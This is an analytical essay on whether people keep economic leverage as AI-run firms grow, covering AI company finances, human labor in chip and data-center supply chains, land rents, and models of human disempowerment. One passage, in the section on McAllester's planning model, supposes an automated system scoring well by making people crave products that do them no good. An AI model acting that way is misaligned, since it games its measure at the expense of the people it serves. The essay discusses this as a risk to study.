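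The model also assumes that each buyer is large enough to notice whether its money comes back. That may be true of a government deciding on a tariff, and Cai and colleagues suggest applying their method to tariffs and buy-local policies, but it is not true of a hospital. If an AI-run firm charges 30 to read a scan and a human radiologist charges 45, paying the radiologist keeps money in the human-run sector, but hardly any of it returns to that hospital. So the hospital buys the cheaper reading, even if hospitals as a group would be better off supporting radiologists. People acting separately would therefore tend to keep buying from AI-run firms until their money ran low. To refuse as the model predicts, they would need to coordinate, with all the difficulties of a buyers' coalition.

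The agents in the model give up any benefit today for a higher average in the distant future, but a patient with pneumonia needs a reading now. Cai and colleagues plan to let agents value the present more, which should often make it sensible for them to run down their money. They also leave a growing money supply for later work. A government could create money and give it to people to spend in each round, which would work as long as AI-run firms accepted the currency. The model also omits shares in AI-run firms, whose dividends would help people in much the same way as a higher q.

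These objections weaken the predictions about who trades with whom more than they weaken the formula q/(p + q). The formula is a fair guide to how fast people lose money when spending habits don't change and nothing replaces what they lose.

### Payments as a guide to production

If a government keeps refilling people's accounts, their payments guide what suppliers make, even when suppliers want nothing that people sell. McAllester (2026), in *Alignment of a Total Automation Economy*, examines this role of payments in an economy where people take no part in production or management. He compares purchases to votes because people choose what the economy produces by buying what they want.

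The Soviet economist Leonid Kantorovich published the mathematics in 1939 as a method of planning production. The economy has a supply of natural resources and a list of processes, each of which turns some goods into others. A plan sets how fast each process runs, and it must not use up more of any good than the economy has. The aim is to maximize what people consume, with each good weighted by the price people pay for it.

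Suppose electricity is the only scarce resource. The computing for one scan reading uses three units of electricity, and people pay 60 for a reading. They also pay 25 per unit for electricity to heat their homes. Three units bring in 75 as heating and only 60 as a reading, so a planner should move some electricity to heating. As homes get warmer, people pay less for additional heat, and as readings become scarcer, they pay more for each one. The planner should stop when three units bring in the same amount in both uses, for example, when electricity for heating sells at 22 per unit and a reading sells at 66.

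People never buy computing directly in this economy, so it has no market price. Kantorovich's method assigns it a shadow price, the value of one more unit in making the things people do buy. An hour of computing is worth 66 here. At these prices, every process in use exactly breaks even, and no idle process would make a profit if started. McAllester argues that the planner's condition and the market's are equivalent, so separate AI-run firms that each pursue profit at these prices have no reason to depart from the plan. Human purchases determine the value of everything, including the power station.

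Alexander's loop of steel and mining robots would shut down under this system. People buy neither product, so each has value only if it helps make something they do buy. A loop that contributes nothing to consumers would run at a loss because it would use electricity that people would pay for.

That protection comes entirely from the aim McAllester assumes. The economy serves human customers because somebody has set it up to do so, and their payments do not have to compensate any supplier. If AI-run firms could also bid for finished products for their own purposes, their spending would direct production just as people's does. If people held 1% of all money, they would then have about 1% of the influence over what is produced. A firm could still learn from people's purchases what they want, but this would be useful only if the firm wanted to sell to them.

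McAllester notes that even among people, the rich have more influence over prices, although the needs of the poor are more pressing. He suggests that prices would reflect human values better if everyone had the same basic income. He leaves open whether an automated system pursuing this aim could go wrong as the economy changes. For example, because prices measure what people will pay, a system could score well by making them crave a product that does them no good. The mathematics also describes a plan that no small change would improve, but a much better plan may exist. A real system would have to adjust production step by step and measure prices again after each step.

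### Who pays AI companies today

The financial accounts of OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT) and Anthropic show how much large sellers of AI need their customers' money while human-run firms supply nearly everything those sellers buy. Both companies have human managers, so their accounts are not evidence of how AI-run firms would behave.

Anthropic's finances are better documented because it had to publish a prospectus, Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), before selling shares to the public. Its revenue was $386 million in 2024, $4.59 billion in 2025 and $16.29 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* (2026). Revenue for the year had reached $33 billion by the end of September, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026). US rules require the annual accounts in a prospectus to be audited,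 but not accounts for part of a year, which companies usually leave unaudited. The 2025 figure is therefore more reliable than those for 2026.

OpenAI's prospectus is still confidential. The company ended November 2026 with about $50 billion in annualized revenue, according to unnamed people cited in *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026), a Wall Street Journal story carried by Hindustan Times. OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, had publicly given nearly the same figure for the end of September. Both figures are unaudited. They add revenue from active subscriptions to a yearly projection of recent usage, so they are not what OpenAI earned in a year.

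Reported revenue figures can be far off. In September, reports put OpenAI's annualized revenue at about $70 billion. According to Business Today's *OpenAI revenue correction exposes $20 billion estimate gap* (2026), investors had taken a figure of $40 billion from August and added the 70% growth that OpenAI later told them about. An unnamed person instead told CNBC that the higher figure counted gross revenue from OpenAI's partnerships to make it easier to compare with Anthropic's, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI revenue gap sparks fresh scrutiny of AI valuations* (2026).

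Most of Anthropic's money comes from businesses. An analyst interviewed in Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* before the prospectus became public put their share at roughly 80%. By September, more than 11,900 customers had each brought in at least $100,000 over the previous year, and the five largest accounted for about a quarter of revenue. OpenAI serves more than a billion people a week and over two million businesses, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI’s annualised revenue crosses $40 billion as AI growth accelerates* (2026), but OpenAI's headline revenue figure does not separate the two groups. Advertising in ChatGPT, which businesses pay for only because people see it, accounts for $3 billion of annualized revenue.

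The 80% of revenue that comes from businesses also depends on people, who run those businesses and supply their money as customers, taxpayers or investors. A bank that pays Anthropic for help with its software, for example, recovers the cost from account holders. Anthropic estimates that 5% to 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers who were breaking its terms of service. According to Mint, these customers probably include other AI developers that train their models on Claude's answers.

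Customers have only recently begun to cover Anthropic's operating costs. The company's revenue and operating losses imply that customers paid for about 11% of these costs in 2024, 36% in 2025 and 96% in the first half of 2026. Investors' money covered the rest. *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reports that the company made its first operating profit, close to $1 billion, in the second quarter of 2026. *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) reports a net loss of $80.7 billion for the half-year, but this is a poor measure of how much of the costs customers cover. About $72.4 billion of it was an accounting charge, recorded because Anthropic's rising valuation increased the value of notes held by investors.

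The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) reported that computing and infrastructure took 55% of Anthropic's revenue in that half-year, down from 201% a year earlier. The money goes to firms such as Amazon and Google, which have staff, shareholders and power companies to pay. In the terms of Cai and colleagues' model, q is close to 1, meaning that nearly every dollar an AI company spends goes to people or human-run firms. A customer's payment is valuable to Anthropic because the company can get chips and electricity only from suppliers who want money.

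Anthropic had raised $141 billion from investors and still had $131 billion of it, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). At the rate it was spending in the first half of 2026, that would have kept it running for nearly four years without any customers. But it has signed purchase commitments and leases worth $900.9 billion, mostly for computing, and about half of that falls due by the end of 2030. That half is more than twice its cash and the $81 billion from its share sale combined. Anthropic needs annual revenue in the hundreds of billions to recoup what it has committed, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (2026). Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that overestimating growth by a single year could bankrupt the company.

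Muppidi and Hirsch (2026) point out in *Seven numbers that explain Anthropic's business after IPO announcement* that many of Anthropic's customers have no long-term contracts and can cut their spending at any time. Losing one of its five largest customers would reduce Anthropic's revenue by about 5% on average.

OpenAI depends more on investors than Anthropic does. It loses far more money on less revenue, and has about $750 billion of computing commitments through the end of the decade, equal to 15 years of revenue at its current rate. It reported more than $130 billion on its balance sheet at the end of September. But investors put up money because they expect customers to follow. OpenAI's annualized revenue barely grew in October and November, leaving it nearly 20% below the company's internal outlook for the quarter, according to one of the Journal's unnamed sources. Investors told the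 paper they had become more worried about OpenAI's finances, and the company recently reduced the size of its latest funding round and the valuation it was seeking.

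## Human labor that AI-run suppliers would still buy

Nearly every dollar that Anthropic and OpenAI spend today reaches people, because people still build the data centers, run the chip plants and repair the power lines. An AI-run firm that needed such work would have to keep paying for it, and the workers could spend their wages on what AI-run suppliers sell, such as scan readings or electricity. The workers could also stop production by walking out, which is a stronger threat than a hospital can make by refusing to buy.

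### Who keeps AI systems running

The supply chain for AI starts in mines that produce very pure quartz. Factories make silicon wafers, and chip plants use lithography machines to etch circuits into them. The most advanced of these machines come from one Dutch company, ASML. Builders put up data centers to hold the chips, and power companies supply the electricity. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, which measures what AI systems can do, covered most of these steps in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, in January 2026. She was describing a self-sufficient AI population, meaning AI systems with enough robots and factories to keep making copies of themselves if every person died. They would have to repair power stations and buildings just to avoid shutting down. To grow for long, they would also have to do the mining, manufacturing and construction.

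At present, people do part of the work at every step. In another post on Planned Obsolescence, Cotra points out that removing all the people from any major sector would cut its output to zero, just as it would have a thousand years ago. Combine harvesters, for example, do not bring in a crop without people. Human labor is therefore an essential input, meaning that production stops without it, however much of everything else is available.

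Cotra expects each sector to pass three thresholds. At adequacy, machines can just barely produce something without people. At parity, losing the AI systems would reduce output more than losing the people would. At supremacy, output would rise if the people left, as is already true in chess, where human help can only make a program play worse. A strike by every worker would stop production before adequacy, slow it between adequacy and supremacy, and increase it after supremacy. People could therefore keep selling their labor for years after they lost the power to stop production.

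In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra and Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes about AI and robotics, disagree by decades about when AI systems will be self-sufficient. Cotra thinks this is more likely than not within ten years and possible within five. Lee puts the chance at less than 10% within 20 years. His median estimate is 50 years, and he gives a 10% to 20% chance that it never happens.

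Lee's main reason is that the remaining work is scattered and awkward. Somebody has to climb telephone poles to replace cables, crawl under buildings to connect them, and be on site at a mine in Chile to handle what its machines cannot. Much of the knowledge is also unwritten. Lee thinks that if everyone in the chip industry vanished but the machines and textbooks remained, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the plants, because technicians in Taiwan know which settings prevent which faults on each machine. Cotra replies that companies will train AI systems on this knowledge because doing so is profitable, and that more capable systems could work out the rest by trial and error.

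Chip workers have some leverage now. According to Cotra, AI companies are already straining the capacity of TSMC, the Taiwanese firm that makes most of the advanced chips. Clara Collier, who interviewed Cotra and Lee, noted that plans to make more chips in the United States keep running into a shortage of trained workers. But the shortage also gives chipmakers a reason to automate. Lee is less sure they would gain much, since he expects they have already automated most routine work and keep people mainly to fix broken machines.

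Robots do little of this work so far. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, Denain and Rivière (2026) expect nearly unlimited demand for a robot that could replace a worker at a fraction of the cost, but they note that robots are physical objects and can't be copied like software. Cotra believes manufacturers now make thousands or tens of thousands of humanoid robots. Starting at 10,000 a year and doubling output every year, they would need about 13 years to build 100 million. Lee thinks it would take 10 to 20 years to get from a working prototype to that number, and he doesn't believe anyone has a suitable prototype yet. Cotra agrees that today's humanoids are not very useful, but she blames their control software more than their bodies. Lee thinks their hands are too clumsy and they break too often. A robot that needs factory repairs every week would be a poor replacement for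 a worker, whose small cuts heal on their own.

Lee has previously expected a technology to spread quickly. Six years before the interview, he visited a company that makes sidewalk delivery robots and wrote that they seemed about to be everywhere. The company has grown a lot since then, but the robots are still not everywhere, even though Lee doesn't think they needed a technical breakthrough. This is one case in a low-margin business, so it may be a poor guide to chip plants, where delays cost far more.

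Neither forecast is based on a count of the work people do. Cotra guesses that today's AI systems need tens of millions of people to sustain them, and she would like someone to map the whole supply chain and track how that number changes. She and Lee also disagree about how low the number could go before it reaches zero. Cotra can imagine AI systems directing millions of machines and only a few thousand people, who wear cameras and earpieces and do as they are told. Lee thinks that even then the number of people would be in the tens of millions.

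Demand for human physical labor could rise before it falls. In *The Industrial Explosion*, Davidson and Hadshar (2025) expect AI systems to start by directing human workers, which they think could raise physical output tenfold within a few years. They expect robot factories that can copy themselves about once a year to come later. AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* uses the US government's tables of what each industry buys from the others to estimate a similar pace, with physical output doubling roughly every year in a fully automated economy. Both estimates assume that AI can already do all the thinking, and Davidson and Hadshar call theirs a rough research note. If they are right about the order of events, electricians' bargaining power might peak and then collapse soon afterwards.

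### When AI work makes human work more valuable

A new machine can raise a worker's pay or replace her, depending on whether the work still needs her. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, express this with a production function, a formula for how much an economy makes from what it puts in. Output depends on physical capital K, which includes buildings, chips and robots, and on S, the thinking that directs the machines. People and AI both contribute to S:

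*S = (βH^ω + (1 − β)AI^ω)^(1/ω)*

H is human cognitive work, and β is its weight. The exponent ω describes how well AI can substitute for people. If ω is 1, AI and human work add together, so enough AI can make up for having no people. If ω is below zero, they are complements, and neither is much use without the other.

Suppose H is 1 and the weights are equal. If ω is 1, raising AI from 1 to 100 raises S from 1 to 50.5. If ω is −1, the same increase raises S only to 1.98, and no amount of AI can raise it above 2 because human work is the bottleneck. In this second case, when firms pay for each kind of work according to what it adds, people receive nearly all the pay for thinking.

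| AI work per unit of human work | People's share of pay for cognitive work, ω = −1 | ω = 0.5 | ω = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 10 | 91% | 24% | 9% |
| 100 | 99% | 9% | 1% |

The owners of physical capital also take a share of total income. Growiec and colleagues assume that K and S are complements and that people keep building more capital. If AI remains a tool, or can do only some of the essential tasks, the shares of labor and capital stabilize and the share paid for AI software falls to zero. If AI can replace people in every essential task, labor's share falls to zero. The software's share also falls to zero, because anyone with the hardware can run more copies. Chips and robots are then the scarce inputs, and their owners receive nearly all the income.

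In this model, automating most tasks therefore does not have to ruin workers. If AI takes over nine of ten essential tasks, everyone moves to the tenth, which becomes scarcer and better paid as the economy grows. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) finds that if computing power grows without limit, human labor persists as long as at least one essential physical task is impossible to automate. If computing power eventually stops growing, labor persists even if that task can be automated, provided that doing so is expensive enough.

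This is good news for people as a group, but most of them may not benefit. The formula treats human work as a single pool, so anyone can move into the remaining tasks. If the tenth task is repairing lithography machines, the pay goes to those who can do it. Ten thousand technicians earning $10 million a year each would receive $100 billion, or about $12 for every person alive. Chipmakers would also want to replace these technicians more than any other workers. The formula takes ω as given, but firms would spend heavily to change it.

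H also leaves out manual work. Growiec and colleagues say in a footnote that manual work may take longer to automate than cognitive work, so a shortage of robots could favor manual workers for a time. Roofers, for example, may keep their bargaining power longer than radiologists.

### Wages that hold up while labor's share disappears

In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), the economist Pascual Restrepo starts with the worst case for labor, in which AI can do every kind of work if it gets enough computing power. He divides work into two kinds, bottleneck and supplementary. The economy cannot keep growing unless it gets more bottleneck work or pays ever more for it. His examples include producing energy, moving goods and maintaining infrastructure. Supplementary work, such as crafts, hospitality and perhaps academic economics, can stay at a fixed amount while everything else grows.

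He proves that computers eventually do all the bottleneck work or share it with people. If only people maintained the power lines, for example, the amount of maintenance would stay fixed while the rest of the economy grew. Shifting some computing power to maintenance would then raise output, so a competitive economy would do it. Some supplementary work may stay with people forever, because computing power is more valuable in other uses.

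An hour of human work is then worth the computing power it saves. If an AI system needs 10 units of computing to do what a nurse does in an hour, and each unit could produce $4 of output elsewhere, her hour is worth $40. A hospital that had to pay her more would use the AI system instead. Firms have left some supplementary work unautomated because the pay for it is below this cap.

More computing power does not by itself lower the cap, but it does shrink labor's share of income. Suppose all human work is worth 100 units of computing. If data centers supply another 100 units, labor gets half of all income. If they supply 9,900, labor gets 1%, although each worker earns as much as before. This is close to what Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment. People can still afford to have their scans read, but a diagnostic firm choosing what to build next has little reason to consider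 what they want.

Restrepo puts the world's computing capacity at about 10²¹ operations a second and a human brain's at 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸, so eight billion brains together have between 80,000 and 8 million times as much. If the world's computing capacity doubled every six months, the rate Growiec and colleagues cite for the computing used by frontier AI models, it would match all those brains in 8 to 11.5 years. Seven more doublings would bring labor's share below 1%. Total capacity probably grows more slowly, since AI companies get some of theirs by outbidding other users. The number of operations in a brain is also only a crude guide to what an AI system needs to do the same job.

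Restrepo also argues that workers as a group would earn at least as much as they did before AI. If a small cross-section of workers moved to a zone without AI and worked the old way, they would produce as much as they used to. If they had been adding less than that to the AI economy, moving them would raise total output, and a competitive economy would already have moved them. Total wages therefore cannot be lower than before.

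The argument depends on labor and computing being the only scarce inputs. People in the zone would also need fields, buildings and electricity, and they would have to outbid data centers for them. Restrepo thinks the damage would be limited, partly because AI would help expand the supply of energy and usable land. He adds that wages and rents together would still rise, and that people own the land as well as their labor, but landlords would benefit more than their tenants.

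The floor also applies to total wages, so people with a particular skill can still earn less. If the computing needed for every task fell by half, the nurse's hour would still be worth $40, because each unit of computing would produce twice as much. If it fell by half only for nursing, she would get about $20 unless she could do something else. Pay can rise in the version of the model where AI also does scientific research, because better technology makes each unit of computing more productive and so raises the value of work that saves computing. Labor's share of income still goes to zero, because the amount of computing keeps growing too.

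The path to this outcome can be rough, depending on what limits automation. If the main limit is computing power, firms automate gradually and workers move between tasks. If the limit is knowing how to automate a task, the last people who can do that task earn a premium, which vanishes as soon as somebody finds out how to automate it. A union that judged its position by those high wages could badly misjudge how long it had left to bargain.

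*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) disputes Restrepo's claim that people would not be missed. It argues that growth is limited by the checking of AI systems' work. If an economy adds AI workers faster than people can verify their output, it fills up with output that only looks useful, which gradually damages the things that do work. People would therefore still earn money by choosing goals, checking results and accepting liability for failures.

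Some qualities are hard to check without asking people, such as whether a bridge is ugly or a treatment is worth its side effects. This is a good reason for people to want human inspectors, but a weaker reason for AI-run firms to pay for them, because those qualities matter to a supplier only if its customers are people or the law requires it to consider them. A steelworks that sells to a robot maker needs steel that the robot maker will accept, and AI systems can test steel.

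### Hiring someone who is worse at everything

A firm may hire a person even when its machines are better at every task. The economist David Ricardo used this principle, called comparative advantage, to explain why countries trade. *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (Smith, 2024) applies it to people and AI.

Suppose a robot can make 1,000 parts or 100 care visits in an hour, and a person can make one part or one visit. The robot is far better at both, but the firm gives up 10 parts for each visit the robot makes, while the person gives up only one. If the firm pays the person 5 parts for a visit, it gives up 5 parts instead of 10, and the person earns 5 parts in an hour instead of making one. Any wage between 1 and 10 parts leaves both better off. The wage will be close to 10 if firms compete for scarce workers and close to 1 if workers compete for scarce jobs.

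A better robot would not change this. If it could make 10,000 parts or 1,000 visits, each visit would still mean making 10 fewer parts. Smith argues that abundance never removes the advantage, because a richer society finds more uses for AI, and any hour an AI spends on a care visit is one it can't spend on the best of those uses.

The argument works only if the robot's time is scarce. Suppose the firm already makes all the parts it can sell and can rent another robot for the equivalent of 200 parts an hour. That robot can make 100 visits an hour, at a cost of 2 parts each, so the firm will not pay a person more than 2 parts a visit. When Smith reposted *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* in 2026, he stressed that the argument depends on a limit that applies to AI but not to people, such as a shortage of computing power or a law restricting the land and energy that data centers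 use. He thinks a limit on computing is realistic because the cost of a chip plant has tended to double every four years, for reasons that have little to do with energy prices.

Steve Newman objects in *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies* that the principle depends on simplifying assumptions that fail in situations far from the one it was meant for. The example relies on at least two such assumptions: that dealing with the person costs nothing, and that the person can live on the wage.

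Somebody has to give the person an address, answer questions, check that the visit took place and arrange the payment. If this takes 72 seconds of a robot's time, worth 20 parts at 1,000 parts an hour, the firm loses money even if the person works for free. With a wage of 5, hiring is worthwhile only if these tasks take less than 18 seconds per visit. If the robot becomes ten times faster at its other work, the limit falls to 1.8 seconds, and the robot would have to do these tasks ten times faster to stay within it. Greater abundance leaves comparative advantage intact, but it can make the robot time spent waiting for people worth more than the firm gains by hiring them.

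A human-run agency could solve much of this problem. If it sold the firm a thousand visits under one contract and handled the questions itself, a cost of 20 parts would come to 0.02 parts per visit. The firm would still have to accept the pace and mistakes of human work, which matter far more in one step of a fast production line than in a standalone visit. So people would probably keep the jobs they could do separately from the machines.

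The cost of living is a harder problem to solve. Suppose the land and energy needed to support a person for each hour they work could instead produce 50 parts. The firm will pay at most the value of 10 parts for that hour, so the wage cannot cover the person's food and housing when AI-run firms can bid for the same land and energy. Someone with savings or a pension might still take the job for extra income.

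This is roughly what happened to horses. They kept their comparative advantage in pulling things after the car arrived, but as Smith says, the stables and care they needed became worth more in other uses, and their numbers collapsed. *On Comparative Advantage and AGI* argues that no economic law guarantees as many jobs as there are people who want them, or a wage above any particular level. Smith accepts that AI could bid up the price of energy until people could not afford food, and expects governments to prevent this with taxes or limits on AI's use of resources. If they did, people would depend on the government's power over the firms for their living, because the firms' need for workers would not have been enough to support them.

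### Talking to ants

Grace (2023), in *We don't trade with ants*, disputes the argument that a much more capable AI would not trade with us, just as we do not trade with ants. She thinks ants could do plenty of useful work, such as cleaning inside pipes, mending things in narrow gaps or keeping other insects off crops. She estimates that a colony of a million ants eats about $3 worth of sugar a day and could clean the floor of a small cafeteria for $5, while a human cleaner costs around $35 an hour. We could not get most of this work by force. We fail to hire ants because we cannot tell them what we want or what we would pay, and an ant may not have the memory to keep a promise it made five minutes ago.

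AI systems can already talk to people, so a communication barrier would not stop them from hiring us. Nor would they have to explain everything they know. Ants would gain a lot from understanding just one offer, such as a plate of honey in the garden if they leave the house. Grace therefore thinks we should not assume people would become useless to AI systems, even if those systems took all power from us.

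But Grace acknowledges that ants have one advantage in this comparison. They can do things that we cannot, while AI systems will probably eventually be able to do everything people do. People would be far easier to deal with than ants but might have less to sell. Grace mentions that even an unskilled creature can be worth paying to move out of the way. However, it can bargain this way only while moving it by force costs more than paying it, and if it can understand an offer, it can also be threatened instead of paid.

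Trust may be a bigger obstacle than language. An AI-run firm could write a clear contract with a human technician and still face the risk that she would strike, talk to a competitor or shut down a machine she thought was dangerous. Those risks count against hiring her, as do the seconds spent on instructions. The ability to do such things also gives workers much of their leverage, so an AI-run firm might choose a slightly worse robot over a technician to avoid it.

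### Work that people want from people

For some services, customers may want a person even if a machine performs better. *On Comparative Advantage and AGI* lists entertainment, professional sports and companionship as examples. People still watch humans play chess, although a cheap program would beat any human player.

Restrepo thinks this preference is weaker than people suppose. He asks whether a parent would keep a sick child from a far better AI doctor because it lacked the human touch, and whether anyone would insist on a human therapist if an AI never got tired and had the skills of the world's best. His examples are persuasive for services people buy to get a result, but less so for a football match or an evening with a friend, where part of what the customer wants is for the people involved to be human, and computing can't supply that.

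Even a strong preference for work done by humans gives people little bargaining power with AI-run firms, because the buyers who have that preference are people. A power company run by AI gains nothing from a string quartet unless somebody has built AI systems that enjoy music. When one person sells a concert to another, the human-run sector as a whole gains no money to buy electricity.

An AI-run firm might hire people to provide companionship to its human customers. Suppose an AI-run care company charges patients 60 for a visit from a human carer and pays the carer 45. The firm buys human labor with its human customers' money, and people as a whole end up with 15 less. If the patients run out of money, the carer loses her job. The baristas in Stockholm are in a similar position, except that Andon Labs has been covering the shortfall in revenue.

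Such work can still spread money among people once some of them have received it in another way. A retired teacher whose pension fund owns shares in the power company can spend her dividends on concert tickets, and the musicians can use the money to pay their electricity bills. The musicians' living then depends on her dividends continuing.

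## Land, energy and minerals under human ownership

If technicians become too expensive, an AI-run firm may eventually be able to run more copies of an AI system or build more robots, but the amount of land on Earth hardly changes, and people and their governments own nearly all of it. Landowners could therefore keep receiving income from AI-run firms long after their labor had lost its value, and could spend it on scan readings and electricity.

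### Rents in a growing economy

Suppose an economy produces 1,000 a year and landowners receive 5% of it, or 50. AI-run firms then raise output to 100,000. If landowners still receive 5%, they get 5,000. A family that used to live on rents of 5 now gets 500 without doing anything new.

The same change hurts tenants. Suppose a tenant earns 10 and pays 2 in rent for the plot she lives on, and the rent rises to 200. If her wage has not risen, she can keep her rent at 2 only by living on a hundredth of the land. Someone who owns the plot she lives on doesn't have to pay the higher rent, but she can spend her gain only by selling or letting some of her land.

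Land's share might not stay at 5%. It would fall if firms found ways to use less land, such as taller buildings, but it would have to drop to 0.05% for total rents to return to 50. If using less land proved hard, its share could rise instead.

The supply of energy and minerals is less fixed than the supply of land. Mining companies open new deposits, and people use far less than a thousandth of the energy in the sunlight that reaches Earth. For years, the main limits on electricity might be grid connections, turbines and permits, all of which firms or governments can supply more of. Owners of sunny land or copper deposits would collect very high rents only once good sites became scarce.

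How much these rents help people in general depends on how widely they are shared. Alaska pays its residents a yearly dividend from a fund built on oil revenue, so even residents who own no land get some income from minerals. Other governments could tax rents and distribute the money. Unlike a tax on robots, which might lead to fewer being built, a tax on land rents would not reduce the amount of land.

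### People and machines sharing a fixed resource

The economist Korinek (2018), in *Humans, Artificially Intelligent Agents, and the Return of Malthus*, treats people and machines in the same way. Both supply work, and both use up goods to maintain themselves and multiply. People need food and housing, for example, and machines need power and spare parts. Each group grows when it gets more than its upkeep and shrinks when it gets less. In the simplest version, output Y depends on a fixed resource T, such as land, and on the work of H people and M machines:

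*Y = T^α (aH + bM)^(1 − α)*

Here a and b are the amounts of work that one person and one machine do, and α is the share of output that goes to whoever owns the land. Suppose that share is half, a machine does ten times as much work as a person, and each person or machine needs one unit of output a year. Also suppose the land would support 1,000 people without machines. The numbers of people and machines then settle at levels that depend on who owns the land.

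| Share of the land that people own | People | Machines | Total output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2,800 | 2,200 | 5,000 |
| 50% | 2,000 | 5,600 | 7,600 |
| 10% | 500 | 9,000 | 9,500 |
| 0% | 0 | 10,000 | 10,000 |

When people own all the land, machines let it support nearly three times as many people as before. People's wages cover only a tenth of their upkeep, and rent covers the rest. The machines earn just enough to maintain themselves, and Korinek says one could equally describe them as the property of people or as "emancipated but broke." If people own about a fifth of the land, the population is the same as it was without machines. If they own none, they cannot live on their wages and die out, while total output reaches its highest level, so growth in output is a poor guide to how people are doing.

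The head counts are only illustrative, because they assume that higher rents lead to more people. Over the past two centuries, people in richer countries have had fewer children, so higher rents might bring more comfort instead. People whose wages are below the cost of living would still depend on title, because they need another source of income however many children they have.

Korinek then lets machines improve without limit and allows for more than one product. The value of human labor and the number of people both fall toward zero unless at least one of three conditions holds: people keep all the property, the resources needed to make what people consume are of no use to machines, or human labor remains essential to something machines need, as it would if only people could repair lithography machines. The first condition looks stricter than necessary, because in the example half of the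 land is enough for people to survive, as long as they never sell it.

Human owners might well sell to AI-run firms. Suppose a plot brings in 1 a year. An owner who wants a 5% return values it at 20, but an AI-run firm content with 2% would pay 50. *Artificially Intelligent Agents in Our Economy* (Korinek, 2018) includes greater patience, higher productivity and outright force among the ways machines could accumulate resources. It also lists a policy called a "human reservation," in which people hold restricted property rights. If the restriction barred them from selling, some owners would miss out on a good price, but their grandchildren would still have the land. Someone who sold and put the money into company shares would depend on those shares instead.

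### What a landowner can demand

An AI-run firm that needs a site must satisfy the site's owner and any regulator who could forbid the project, but not the firm's customers. If the diagnostic firm wants a farmer's field beside a substation, the farmer can ask a high price. The hospital may pay more for its scans if rising land prices make new data centers more expensive.

The next-best field limits the farmer's leverage. Suppose the firm would make 100 on this field and 90 on another, whose owner will accept 5. It could make 85 there after paying for the land, so it will not pay the first farmer more than 15. The firm needs land, but it rarely needs one particular field. The farmers could ask for much more if they all sold through one body. A government is already in a similar position because it can refuse permits for every site within its borders.

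A government can also use its leverage to help customers who own no land. For example, it could approve a data center on condition that the owner serves local hospitals at a regulated price. Texas already sets conditions that favor other users of the grid. Kern (2026), in *Texas’ First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze Went To SpaceX’s $24B Starbase*, reports that a 2025 law, Senate Bill 6, makes large new users pay for most of the grid upgrades they need and accept disconnection in an emergency. In a shortage, the grid operator can keep power flowing to homes, no matter how much a data center would pay for it.

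An owner's leverage over a site also changes with time. A farmer who sells land to the firm has no leverage after the sale, but one who leases it can bargain again when the lease ends, and by then the firm may have a building there that it cannot move. A utility keeps some leverage as long as the firm needs its power. All of this assumes that courts would enforce the owner's title against the firm.

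### How AI-run firms could outbid people

People also need land, water and power, so they have to compete with AI-run firms for any they do not own. Losing that competition is one way people could reach what Kulveit and colleagues call absolute disempowerment. They expect markets to shift resources toward AI systems if those systems use the resources more efficiently than people do. Thinking could become cheap at the same time, so people might have plenty of entertainment in virtual worlds but struggle to pay for heating.

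Suppose people spend 100 a year on 100 units of electricity. Power companies expand supply to 150 units, but AI-run firms bid the price up from 1 to 5 per unit. People who still have 100 to spend can now buy only 20 units, even though total supply has grown by half.

The economist Amartya Sen argued in *Poverty and Famines* (1981) that people have starved in this way. He used "entitlement" to mean everything a person can legally obtain by trading, growing, working or receiving gifts. A famine begins when many people's entitlements no longer include enough food, which can happen even without an unusual shortage. Sen calculated that Bengal's food supply in 1943 was only about 5% below the average of the previous five years and 13% higher than in 1941, when there was no famine. But wartime spending had raised incomes in Calcutta and pushed up the price of rice, while rural laborers' wages lagged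 far behind. Sen estimated that the famine killed about three million people.

Some historians dispute the harvest figures and think crop disease caused a much larger shortage. But Sen's argument does not depend on Bengal alone. He found that Bangladesh had more food available per person in 1974 than in the years just before and after, yet floods had put many laborers out of work. He also stressed that people can starve while everyone respects property rights. Merchants could legally sell rice to the highest bidder, just as a power company could legally sell electricity to a data center.

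The AI case looks worse than Calcutta's because a growing AI-run sector might have a use for any amount of electricity, while Calcutta's better-paid workers could eat only so much rice. Where food exists, giving money to people who have lost their income can prevent a famine. But if AI-run firms can keep outbidding these people, the extra money may mostly raise prices. Korinek's reservation has an advantage over a fixed cash payment because a guaranteed quantity of power, water or farmland would protect people whatever the price.

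Data centers do not yet use enough of the world's electricity to have this effect globally. The International Energy Agency estimated that they used about 415 terawatt-hours in 2024, around 1.5% of the total, and expected this to more than double by 2030. Local effects are already larger. In Abilene, Texas, where Oracle is developing a campus for OpenAI's Stargate project, Kern reports that rents have risen by nearly 50%. This hurts tenants with fixed incomes whatever the cause, but it is weak evidence of machines outbidding people, since construction workers who move there also need housing.

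### Places that refused or delayed data centers

Disputes over data-center sites are the best available test of how much leverage local owners and governments have. People run all the companies involved, but those companies need land, water and power for much the same reasons as an AI-run firm would.

In August 2025, the city council of Tucson, Arizona, voted unanimously against annexing the site of a data-center complex called Project Blue. Annexation would have given the complex access to city water. The developer, Beale Infrastructure, continued the project under county rules and changed the design to use far less water for cooling. By December, state regulators had approved its power contract with the local utility. In October 2025, Microsoft dropped a plan for a data center in Caledonia, Wisconsin, after residents objected, and said it would look for another site in the region.

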